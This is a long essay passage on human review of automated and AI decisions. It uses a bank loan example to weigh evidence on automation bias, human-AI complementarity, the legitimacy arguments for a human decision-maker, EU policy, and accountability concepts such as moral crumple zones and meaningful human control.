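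Training in AI use hasn't removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered recommendations, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

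Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70 percent in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The score also covers all six cases, so the effect was probably larger in the three where the advice was wrong. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with correct advice, an overall gap of 14 points would mean a gap of about 28 points in the other three.

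In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable three other language models had rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The result shows that warnings can reduce over-reliance, but three more AI models did part of the checking in place of the physician.

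These experiments have two common weaknesses as evidence about review. The mammography study and the 2025 trial compare people who received wrong advice with people who received right advice, not with people who worked alone. They show that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would do better without the system. The researchers also made 30 to 50 percent of the advice wrong in the main part of each experiment, and a system in routine use might be wrong much less often.

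The balance between good and bad AI advice matters because advice can improve or worsen human decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without advice. AI assistance can therefore help overall even when automation bias causes a high share of the errors that remain. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI assistance. If assistance had reduced the errors from 100 to 60, about 27 of those 60 would come from automation bias, and patients would still be better off.

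People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice. A bank that replaced its credit score with a colleague's recommendation would still have this problem, although one colleague's mistakes would affect fewer applicants than those of a system that scores everyone.

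### Effort, authority and the child welfare screeners

A reviewer who notices a mistake may still leave it if correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. At the bank, having to justify each override in writing could also discourage corrections.

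Managers can weaken a reviewer's authority without formally removing it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category. EDPS reports that heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidelines made this difficult, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

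Evidence from Allegheny County's child welfare tool shows that reviewers can overcome such obstacles. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong risk scores to the staff who screen reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. A later version of the paper (2022) calls decisions not to follow the tool in such cases "corrective overrides".

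This is strong evidence because the staff were making real decisions and the researchers did not plant the errors. It also fits the idea, which the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not test, that a reviewer with independent information can notice when the system's output doesn't match it. A screener who has heard a worrying call has a reason to doubt a low score. A loan officer who has read the hospital's letter is in a similar position.

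The finding shows that staff override wrong scores more often than right ones (*d* is greater than *f* in the earlier notation), but it doesn't settle whether review reduces errors overall. Review does that only if *d·e* is greater than *f·(1 − e)*, a stricter condition whenever the system is right more than half the time. Staff who overrode 40 percent of wrong scores and 10 percent of right ones would clearly be able to tell them apart. But if 100 of 1,000 scores were wrong, they would correct 40 of those and wrongly override 90 of the 900 right ones.

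Staff who notice a technical fault may not notice a bias that affects every score in the same direction. The scores in Allegheny County were wrong because they differed from what the tool would have calculated without the fault. If the tool itself rated some families too high, the scores that the researchers treated as correct would also be biased.

Newer clinical trials add to the favourable evidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE and reported clinically significant hallucinations (unsupported statements) in 6.5 percent of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. A loan officer can check a wrong income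 figure in much the same way, but has no similar way to check whether a score is 30 points too low.

Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copy AI assessments in everyday work. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who received help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. This result doesn't show that the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, since they could have written the same notes by ignoring its assessments.

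### Do humans and machines complement each other?

The MABA-MABA trap is the assumption that humans and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. EDPS illustrates it with MCAS, the software that adjusted the stabiliser of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing expected pilots to manage unusual situations, but they had too little information and training and struggled to override the software in an emergency. According to EDPS, this failure of coordination contributed to the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. The example shows how badly a combination of human and machine can fail when its designers leave the hardest task to people without preparing them for it, though it doesn't show that every combination will fail.

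Even a well-prepared reviewer has to know when to trust their own judgment. Suppose a system is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions, an officer alone would be right in 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree, on average, in 26 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of these and the officer in eight. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would decide 98 cases correctly, compared with 90 for an officer who always followed the system and 80 for one who always followed their own view. To improve on the system, the officer has to correct more of its mistakes in those eight cases than they spoil of its 18 correct answers.

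*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reserves the term complementarity for cases in which a human with AI does better than either the human or the AI alone. Many studies have found only that people do better with AI than without it. People can achieve that by always following a system that is more accurate than they are, in which case involving them does not make the decisions more accurate. There might still be ethical or legal reasons to involve them, such as the need to hear from the applicant.

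*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the largest summary of the older experiments. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content, such as writing, showed greater gains. The combination did better than humans alone when humans outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed humans.

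That last finding matters for review because AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, and as they outperform their reviewers on more decisions, more pairs will fall into the unfavourable group. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* already showed this in medicine. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with a language model scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but its better answers were of little use to doctors who didn't recognise them as better.

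The combination does succeed in some cases, despite the average. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either students without it or the model alone. This is complementarity in the strict sense, which researchers have rarely demonstrated, according to the paper.

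The average may be disappointing partly because most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both explanations of the AI's output and feedback on the right answer, but tended to do worse when participants received explanations without feedback. This compares studies that may differ in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

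The pattern fits an older result that EDPS cites to challenge the assumption that explanations improve oversight. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with the help of machine-learning recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing to someone who has never seen how often such recommendations are wrong.

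Loan officers get feedback only on the loans they approve. If an officer approves 30 low-scoring applicants and nine of them default, the officer can study those nine files and learn whom to refuse next time. But nobody finds out how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, so the officer can't learn from wrongful refusals. Years of experience could therefore make officers stricter without making them better at recognising an applicant whose missed payments all date from one stay in hospital.

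## Does a legitimate decision need a human decision-maker?

Loan officers seldom find out which of their refusals were mistakes, so a scoring system could eventually make fewer errors than any of them. If accuracy were the only reason to involve a person, the bank could then leave small loans to the system. Several philosophers and legal scholars believe the applicant would still be missing something. Their arguments have to hold even when the system is more accurate, or every improvement in the system would weaken their case.

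Their main critic, Huq, tested four possible grounds for a right to a human decision when the state distributes benefits or burdens: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and harm to society. He concluded that none supports a general right.

Accuracy is the easiest reason for requiring a human decision-maker to reject. American courts promise people a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level across many cases, not a correct decision in each one. If a machine makes fewer errors than a human, this standard favours the machine. Huq takes seriously the problem of errors that fall mainly on one race or gender, but replacing the machine with a human doesn't solve it, because human errors can fall just as unevenly.

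### Judging a case on its own merits

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) describes individual justice as the idea that each case deserves a judgment based on its own facts, and not on comparisons with earlier cases or generalisations from them. The argument from individual justice is that decision-makers owe each person this kind of assessment, and that a human can provide it, while a system that learns from past cases can only compare the person with those cases. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

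This is attractive in the hospital example because an officer can discount the missed payments even if the bank has never had such a case and no rule mentions it.

But the officer generalises too. To discount the missed payments, the officer has to believe that people who recover from an illness usually start paying again. Huq, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, points out that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations. Ignoring individual differences is not always wrong, either. For example, a general military draft deliberately treats everyone alike, which may make it fairer.

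Binns's argument can still hold if individual justice means using general knowledge to judge whether a rule makes sense in the present case, but individual justice then no longer clearly requires a human. A conventional credit-scoring system cannot make that judgment, whereas a language model can read the hospital's letter and reason about what the missed payments mean. Whether it does so as well as an officer is a question about accuracy, which the argument was meant to avoid. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese largely agrees with Huq but lists one-of-a-kind circumstances among the cases where machines may not have the advantage.

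Individual judgment can also make decisions less consistent. From 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines that had previously bound them. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. Sentences can differ because offenders differ, but an offender whose sentence depends on which judge gets the case has not received individual justice.

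Huq gives individual evidence a special role when an official blames someone for a past act. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Someone who looks and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual colour. Someone in another room who guesses blue because of the odds will usually be right, but would have made the same guess if the screen had been red.

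Suppose the bank rejects an applicant as fraudulent only because fraud is common among people with similar files. It would have rejected an honest applicant with the same file, so the practice gives nobody a reason to tell the truth. Predicting that someone will not repay is different because it does not accuse them of anything. Huq adds that most government uses of machine learning are predictions, and that a machine can also be given evidence about the individual. The argument therefore supports only a limit on what evidence can justify blame, and that limit applies equally to a human who relies on statistics about similar people.

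Keeping a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee individual judgment either. In *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, Daly regards discretion that responds to a person's circumstances as vital to the legitimacy of government decisions. One of his examples is an immigration tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green. A caseworker still handled each application, but had to justify to someone more senior any decision to approve a red one. The caseworker could therefore have more reason to refuse a red-rated applicant than a green-rated one with an equally good case.

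### Being heard and receiving reasons

Being heard can matter because it changes the result. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. The argument from such cases is that the affected person often knows something the system doesn't, and that only a human can take it into account.

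Huq objects that people whom the system rightly refused will appeal too, and that reviewers can't always tell true accounts from false ones. Huq also argues that those who appeal may be the people with the most money and education. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 50 wealthy and 50 poor applicants, and 60 percent of the wealthy ones appeal but only 20 percent of the poor ones do. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would help 30 wealthy applicants and only 10 poor ones.

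The law may also leave a reviewer no individual circumstances to consider. A driver who exceeds a limit of 50 miles an hour is still liable if the road was empty, whereas the empty road would be relevant under a rule to "drive reasonably". Similarly, the hospital stay counts only if the bank has to judge whether the applicant will repay, and not if its rule is to refuse anyone with three missed payments.

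Huq would rather improve the system than correct one case at a time, and worries that individual corrections could delay the improvement. But someone who needs housing this month can't wait for a better system next year, and appeals help reveal what needs fixing, as Huq partly accepts. People therefore still need a way to add missing facts, though the recipient doesn't have to be human, since a machine can request a hospital letter and recalculate.

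Being heard might also matter for its own sake. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan argues that people who take part in decisions about themselves exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on this. Huq replies that the law protects personal involvement less than one might expect. Most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they may barely understand.

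In a footnote, however, Huq concedes that he may not have fully answered Allan. Legal examples can't refute the idea that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation, and Huq can only say that he does not find it compelling in general. So he has not refuted Allan's argument, at least for decisions by the state. That argument shows that the person affected must be able to take part, but not yet that the listener must be human.

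A related argument is that power is legitimate only when those who hold it give reasons that the affected person can understand. Huq answers that states constantly act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without explanation. He also argues that an automated decision has reasons behind it, because people supplied them when they chose the system's data and goals.

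Neither answer fully works. Officials often give no reasons, but they may still owe them to someone about to lose a benefit or go to prison. The designers' reasons explain the scoring rule but not its application to this person. Missed payments may be worth counting because they predict default, but that doesn't tell the applicant why the bank counted these ones despite the hospital letter. The applicant can reasonably demand a reason that addresses the letter. The bank could meet that demand with a capable machine, and using a human officer wouldn't guarantee that it did.

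### Dignity

A defender of human decisions may argue that even if a machine can listen and explain, it cannot respect anyone. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished respect for someone's merits from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. Everyone deserves recognition respect equally, whatever their merits. The argument from dignity is that people subject to a serious decision are owed recognition respect from whoever decides, and that only another person can give it.

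Huq complains that "dignity" explains little until someone defines it. A 2011 survey found five different uses of the word by US Supreme Court justices alone. He also doubts that people feel more respected by a human decision-maker. A machine might spare a welfare applicant the humiliation of describing their failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge them in minutes or dislike them.

Coglianese adds that many people already like services with no human involved. For example, eBay offers customers an automated way to settle disputes, and those who have needed it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. This is useful evidence about what customers prefer, but it doesn't answer an argument about what people are owed, because someone can enjoy a service that treats them badly.

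A better objection is that a decision can itself be disrespectful, whoever makes it. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. In the court's view, this would have treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights, even though human officials would have given the order.

Respect can also come from the people who set up a process. Bank managers take applicants seriously as people when they make sure that applicants can explain themselves, receive an honest answer and get mistakes corrected, even if software handles each step. A human officer who sneers while refusing an applicant does not show that respect.

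The dignity argument still has some force where a personal encounter has meaning in itself. A hospital that told a family of a death by automated text message would insult them, even if the message was accurate. Learning of a long prison sentence from a screen might be similar. Huq would answer that such feelings may be a product of their time, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. He may be right, but while people still expect to hear such news in person, an institution that ignores this expectation knowingly shows disrespect. This supports a duty to deliver some decisions in person, but gives little support to a right to a human decision-maker for every small loan.

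### Empathy, mercy and changing places

The usual view is that a machine cannot empathize with the person it judges. Some argue that this matters because a good decision-maker must imagine the other person's position and care about it. Virginia Eubanks, whom Huq cites, also argues that bias against minorities and women is more likely without empathy.

Huq agrees that prejudice is sometimes a failure of empathy, but thinks that giving officials more room for empathy also gives them more room for prejudice, which is harder to correct in thousands of officials than in one system. He cites Britain's National Health Service as proof that a state can be humane without relying on personal contact. This is a strange example, since patients meet doctors and nurses all the time. The general rule that entitles people to treatment supports his point better, because nobody has to win an official's sympathy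 first.

Empathy is valuable partly because it helps people notice things. A sympathetic officer might ask what happened in the spring when the payments stopped, but a well-designed application form can include the same question. Empathy matters beyond accuracy only if it leads the decision-maker to do something that the facts and rules don't already require.

Mercy fits that description. It means sparing someone a consequence that the rules properly impose, such as by forgiving the debt of a borrower who could have paid. Lending to the applicant who was in hospital would correct a mistake rather than show mercy, because the missed payments were poor evidence. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't be the basis of a right.

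This objection reaches its conclusion too quickly. Nobody who enters a lottery is entitled to win, but entrants can complain if the organiser leaves their ticket out of the draw. Similarly, a convicted person might be entitled to face someone capable of mercy without being entitled to mercy.

The best-developed argument of this kind is that judge and judged should, in some meaningful sense, be able to swap roles. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments about machine errors to "wear thin as technology evolves", so they base theirs on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions themselves. A juror can think, "that could have been me", and the verdict is then part of how citizens govern themselves. Because machines are never on trial, they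 conclude that the legal system won't be ready for robot jurors until robots can also be defendants.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They claim that role reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though not that it was why juries came about. Role reversibility fits many other human decision-makers less well. A wealthy judge, for example, is unlikely ever to depend on welfare, though the law would allow it. Requiring a real chance of being in the other person's position would rule out many human judges too, while requiring only a bare possibility would do little to make judges sympathetic.

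Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a different objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that role reversibility is necessary while humans do the judging, but argues that it serves further ends that a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if one purpose is to discourage needlessly harsh rules, citizens could vote on the rules an AI judge applies, knowing that those rules would apply to everyone, including themselves.

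In their reply, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. They partly accept Ebrahimi Afrouzi's framing, because they defend role reversibility by what it achieves. The disagreement depends on whether mercy has to come from someone who could need it. A machine could show mercy if that just means reducing a punishment for good reasons, but not if it means holding back out of a sense of shared weakness and the machine doesn't share that weakness.

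This argument still holds for criminal punishment, but it does not show that a human must make every decision in a case. Huq notes that an official can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has produced a result. Automated sentencing with a human power to pardon would leave room for mercy, though it might not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who want the judgment itself to be an act of self-rule.

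### Harm to society and the search for a general right

Huq's fourth ground concerns effects beyond the individual case. Automation makes it easier for a state to use its power, so it may use it more. He gives the example of drones that kill without human involvement, and suggests that keeping a human in the process might prevent a rapid increase in strikes. Machine learning also favours organisations that already have a lot of data and computing power. If machines replaced judges, the law might stop developing through rulings on unforeseen facts.

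Huq takes these worries seriously but doubts that an individual right would help. Individuals would use it unpredictably, and often against an organisation with far more power than they have. Rights to refuse consent have not given people much control over their data online. If the problem is concentrated power, he thinks it makes more sense to break up that power directly. In 2020 he also saw no strong evidence that people rely too much on machine-learning systems. Experiments have since found such evidence, but it strengthens his view that a human decision is an unreliable safeguard.

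He rejects a general right for individuals to have a human decide after a machine has classified them, and recommends better machines instead. But he would keep machines away from questions with an ethical element, which arise in many trials, because he thought machines could not handle such questions then or in the foreseeable future.

That limit is technical, and the technology has changed a great deal since 2020. A language model can now write a judgment that weighs competing values and answers each side's points. If such judgments became reliably good, Huq's analysis would give little reason to keep human judges. Allan's argument about participation and the argument from role reversibility would still be reasons to keep them, because neither depends on what machines do badly.

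### Human agency in EU policy

EU policy has treated the link between human decision-makers and legitimacy as almost self-evident. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU documents: the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 Guidelines, and the communication in which the Commission adopted the Guidelines' main points. She looked for unstated assumptions in the documents, partly by examining who does what in their sentences.

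The guidelines often describe AI systems as actors that analyse their environment, take actions, and may manipulate people or threaten their autonomy. The guidelines rarely mention the developers who build the systems or the organisations that choose to use them. Humans appear mainly in the abstract, as people whose autonomy is in danger or who are in control. In Koulu's reading, these documents present the technology as the source of the danger and then rely on a human overseer to contain it.

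Koulu argues that the documents ignore decades of research on how poorly people monitor automated systems. They do not discuss whether overseers can do the job, when they should intervene or what expertise they need. They mention human-machine interaction only near the end of the latest document, as a subject for more research. Koulu suggests that the human is there to make automated decisions legitimate, whether or not the oversight works. Law traditionally recognises only humans, and organisations it treats as persons, as decision-makers, so adding a human makes an automated decision look like one that existing law can justify.

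Human control is also politically convenient. Lawmakers can create a right to human oversight, and engineers can add a button for it. Both tasks are much easier than arguing about who gains power from automation.

Koulu's criticism fits those three documents better than the rules that followed. The expert group's later checklist and the AI Act both address over-reliance, though they still leave most of the work to the overseer. Her method can also show only that policymakers assume a connection between human agency and legitimacy, not that the connection is false, a limit she partly acknowledges. She accepts that human involvement might help to justify legal decisions even when it does little to catch errors.

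In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the motives for Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right to a human decision "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop protecting human decisions as such and start supporting human agency, by involving people "before, after, and above the loop" as well as in it.

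Adams-Prassl and Huq both reject a general right to a human decision, but Huq wants better machine decisions, while Adams-Prassl wants people to have more influence over how organisations use machines. A legal right can also fail even if its purpose is sound. If banks satisfy Article 22 by having officers confirm every score, the right does nothing for applicants' dignity, but their dignity may still be at stake.

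### A machine that explains and an officer with a hunch

Two imagined decision-makers help to separate being human from the other qualities people want in a decision-maker. The first is a machine that wrongly refuses three of every 100 reliable applicants. It shows each applicant which facts counted against them, lets them respond and changes its decision when new evidence justifies it. The second is an honest officer with the same error rate, who sometimes refuses people because something about the file feels wrong. The officer has no grudge against anyone and, when asked, admits they can't say what the problem was.

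An applicant who was in hospital is much better able to challenge the machine's decision than the officer's hunch. They can see that the missed payments mattered to the machine and send the letter, but if the officer has a hunch, they can't send anything to answer it. The hunch may be a response to a real detail that the officer can't put into words or a prejudice the officer hasn't noticed, and neither the officer nor the applicant can tell which. American law is wary of hunches for similar reasons. Police officers may not stop someone on a "mere hunch", however sincere they are.

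The machine's explanations help only if they are true. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's later article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), argues that even an accurate AI judge could not base its rulings on the rationales that a valid decision needs. A system might refuse an applicant because of their address and then produce a plausible paragraph about missed payments. The bank can test for this by changing one fact at a time. If the system still refuses the applicant without the missed payments but accepts them with a new address, the explanation is false. The bank can't test a human officer as cleanly, because the officer would remember the original file when shown the altered one.

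Such tests show whether a stated reason affects the result, but not whether the machine understands the reason or accepts it as a good one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection may remain for someone who thinks a valid ruling requires such understanding or acceptance. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest a decision but insufficient without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge. In the imagined case, the machine decides the challenge itself, which can help correct mistakes about the applicant but not faults in the machine's own standard of review.

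The machine does better on participation and reasons, while the officer does better on role reversibility, since officers also apply for loans, and perhaps on recognition respect. Someone who prefers the officer has to believe that these advantages outweigh giving the applicant an answer they can use. That might be plausible for a jury, which in many places gives no reasons for its verdict, but it is hard to believe for a loan. The officer's honesty and humanity don't make a hunch a legitimate basis for refusing someone who has no way to respond.

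### Banks, courts and governments

A court claims much more authority than a bank does. It can take away someone's liberty or property, and it expects obedience even from a person who thinks the ruling is wrong and who usually can't choose a different court. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't order the applicant to do anything, and the applicant can try another lender. The bank needs only a right to decide how to use its money, within laws such as those against discrimination, not a right to govern.

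Koulu draws a similar distinction between legal decisions and everyday automated ones. An algorithm that arranges search results doesn't need the same safeguards as one that decides on refugee status or citizenship. Allan's argument applies to legal decisions because it explains why citizens owe allegiance to the law, which they don't owe to a bank. Role reversibility also applies to legal decisions, since the bank's refusal wasn't meant to be an act of democratic self-rule.

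A benefits agency is closer to a court than a lender is. It applies public rules, and someone who needs housing assistance can't apply to a different government. Under Allan's argument, Catherine Taylor therefore has a stronger claim than a loan applicant to take part in the decision.

The contrast with banks weakens when applicants have no real alternative. If all five lenders in a region buy the same credit score, an applicant whose score is wrongly low will be refused by all of them. The score then has some of the effect of a public decision, although no public body made it. This strengthens the applicant's claim to an explanation, a hearing and a correction. It doesn't by itself require a human to provide them, although a human may be the only practical option if the lenders' system can't read a hospital letter.

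The reach of a system also matters. Scoring small loans for one bank is a limited task, but a single system that decided who could borrow anywhere in a country would come closer to governing people, even if each decision was still about one small loan. The arguments about participation and self-rule would apply more strongly to it.

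## Does a named human make a decision accountable?

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for its consequences. A bank with every right to decide on a loan still has to answer for a wrong decision. Many people think accountability requires a human decision-maker, because nobody can sue or punish software.

### The missing premise

The argument is that someone must answer for a decision that can seriously harm a person, and an AI system can't, so a human must take part in the decision. Corrêa and colleagues make this argument in legal terms. Liability exists to compensate victims and deter misconduct, but courts cannot hold an AI system liable because it has no legal personhood. Human oversight makes it easier to assign liability to a particular person. In their example, a health professional who confirms an AI system's diagnosis can be held accountable if the diagnosis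 harms the patient.

Even if someone must answer for a decision, this argument does not show that a person must take part in making it. A bank is a legal person that can pay compensation, and the prospect of paying can change how it lends. The managers who chose the scoring system are also humans who could answer for the decision, though they never see the applicant's file.

The argument also needs the premise that the person in the process has enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible. Without it, the bank's refusals would count as accountable even if the bank hired someone to sign them unread and take the blame. The control required depends on what the person must answer for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of liability for damages require only simple causal control over events. Criminal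 responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

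One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

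Rules can produce the same effect. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although autopilots now do much of the flying. An autopilot meets certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash results from a confusing handover, the autopilot has still met those standards, so only the pilot can have failed. This is why Elish considers a moral crumple zone more than an ordinary scapegoat.

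Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that they always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish studies a few famous accidents and how people perceived them, mainly in the United States. Her article explains how moral crumple zones arise but can't show how common they are.

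A loan officer with 30 seconds per file could easily take the blame for mistakes that other people helped cause. Suppose the officer refuses an applicant who missed payments during a hospital stay, and the hospital's letter was on page four of the file. The bank's records show that the officer had full authority to override the score and clicked "refuse". They don't show the manager who set a target of 120 files an hour, or the vendor whose score doesn't account for why people miss payments. The software worked as specified and the procedure allowed the officer to object, so the mistake appears to be the officer's alone.

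An officer who spent an hour on the file, read the letter and ignored it would deserve much more of the blame, though the records could look the same in both cases.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. In their view, having a human in the loop is not enough for such control.

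Tracking requires a decision-making system, which can include people as well as software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts were different, the result should change appropriately. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier seems to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it is tracking snow in the background instead of the animals. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

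Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

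Suppose two applicants at the bank have identical payment records, but one missed payments because of a hospital stay and the other through carelessness. An officer who has 30 seconds and doesn't get to the letter explaining the hospital stay refuses both, so the decision doesn't track the difference that matters to the first applicant.

The officer meets only part of the tracing condition. They know that applicants may blame them, but they may never have learned where the score is unreliable. A manager would fully meet the condition if they knew the score's limits, knew how much an officer can read in 30 seconds and expected to answer for the results. Responsibility would then trace back to the manager's decision to set the target, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. If the bank has no such manager, naming the officer doesn't close the responsibility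 gap.

The officer may still share some responsibility. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. An officer who realises that 30 seconds is too short and says nothing for a year has neglected that duty, at least if the bank gave them a safe way to complain.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account leaves open whose reasons the system has to track. If the managers mainly want fast, cheap refusals, a system that delivers them tracks the managers' reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is part of why the commander is culpable. A bank therefore can't defend a refusal just by showing that its lending was under meaningful human control.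 This would help identify who is responsible, but the refusal could still be wrong.

### Counting the questions that matter

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) approach the problem using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model the human is the oracle, but they don't assume that the human's answers are correct.

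They then define a "real query" as a question whose different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If the bank's software asks the officer to confirm having seen the score, then refuses the loan whatever the officer replies, the question is not a real query. The power to stop the process doesn't count as one either.

The number of real queries determines the type of setup. Trivial monitoring has none, and the human can only let the machine continue or stop it, like an officer who can block a refusal letter but can't approve the loan. An endpoint action has one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the result. For example, the system might show a score and the officer then approves or refuses the loan.

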